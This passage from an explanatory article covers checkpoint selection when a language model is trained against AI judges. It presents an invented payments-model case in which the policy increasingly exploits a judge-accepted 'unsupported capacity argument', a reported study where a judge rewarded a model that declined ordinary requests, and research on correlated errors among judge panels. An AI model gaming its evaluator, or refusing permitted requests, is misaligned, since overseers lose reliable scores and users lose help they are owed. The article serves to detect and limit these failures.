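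The last result depends on how often the developer checks. The simulation checked these runs after every 15% of training, and most of the declining runs peaked too late for four more checks. Checking every 5% allowed earlier stops and saved 24% of the planned computation, while checking every 30% saved less than 1%. When the standard deviation of the measurement noise rose to 0.12, only 81% of the stopped runs were declining, and the rule stopped 70% of the declining runs.

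Zhang and colleagues haven't tested the rule on real training runs, which can also level off. When true quality is flat and the errors are independent, three consecutive scores will be in descending order one time in six, so the rule will soon stop such a run by chance. Stopping does little harm if the run really has leveled off, but the rule can also stop a run that is still improving slowly. Counting only declines larger than the measurement error makes this less likely.

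### Choosing a checkpoint for the payments model

In this invented example, a company trains a policy model to write payments architectures and checks it every 50 steps on 300 fixed prompts. It decides in advance to stop training after the reference score falls twice in a row. It then keeps the earliest checkpoint within 0.01 of the best reference score, provided its engineers prefer that checkpoint's drafts to the original model's.

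| Step | Training score | Reference score | Difference | Drafts with the unsupported capacity argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 2% |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 4% |
| 150 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 7% |
| 200 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 12% |
| 250 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 24% |
| 300 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 47% |
| 350 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 71% |

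The reference score falls at steps 300 and 350, so training stops at step 350. The training score is highest at step 350, but the reference score there is slightly lower than at step 150. The reference score peaks at step 250, and step 200 is within 0.01 of that peak, so the rule selects step 200. A difference of 0.01 could easily be measurement error, whereas the share of drafts with the capacity argument doubles between steps 200 and 250.

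Engineers then compare 40 pairs of drafts without knowing which draft in each pair came from step 200 and which came from the original model. They prefer the trained model's draft in 29 pairs, or 73%, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 84%. The company keeps the checkpoint. If the engineers had preferred the trained model's draft in only 18 pairs, the company would have kept none of the checkpoints and looked for an error that the reference judges had missed.

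The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, as it was for the winning drafts, so the company tests the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts before reporting its quality. Before continuing training, it changes the criterion to require payments per second for each site and gives the judge the load model's results. It resumes from step 200 because most drafts at step 350 contain the bad argument.

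### When the reference judges make the same mistakes

All of this depends on the reference score falling when quality falls. If the reference judges also accept the capacity argument, both scores rise together and the table shows no warning. This happened in the Meta and Yale study, where the reference judge gave high scores to a model that declined ordinary requests.

Adding judges helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

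n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The researchers tested three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on a benchmark of response pairs in which the better response was labeled. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. The panel was therefore equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the benchmark's labels, which would make good judges look more alike than they are.

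*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar pattern on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and the first five accounted for 90% of that. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators only 90.9% of the time.

Choosing reference judges from other model families may not be enough to make their errors independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. A frontier model may therefore be a fairly independent check on a small training judge, but a much weaker check on another frontier model. Adding small judges to a frontier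 panel made it more independent, but the three frontier judges alone were slightly more accurate by majority vote (93.3% against 91.5%).

People are the best available check on mistakes that all the judges share, but they are slow. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, an expert comparison took over an hour on average. At that rate, comparing 300 pairs at each of 20 checkpoints would take more than 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. The 40 comparisons in the payments example would take about a week. Experts in *GDPval* also agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so one expert's opinion on a single pair is weak evidence.

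With so few hours available, human graders should spend some of them on drafts that every judge approved, because the scores show where judges disagree but not where they all make the same mistake. For the rental rule, a city lawyer could read 20 drafts from late in the run whose definition of "primary residence" satisfied all the judges. If five contain a loophole, the developer can't rely on the reference score for that criterion when choosing a checkpoint. Finding none would be reassuring, but would rule out only loophole rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence.
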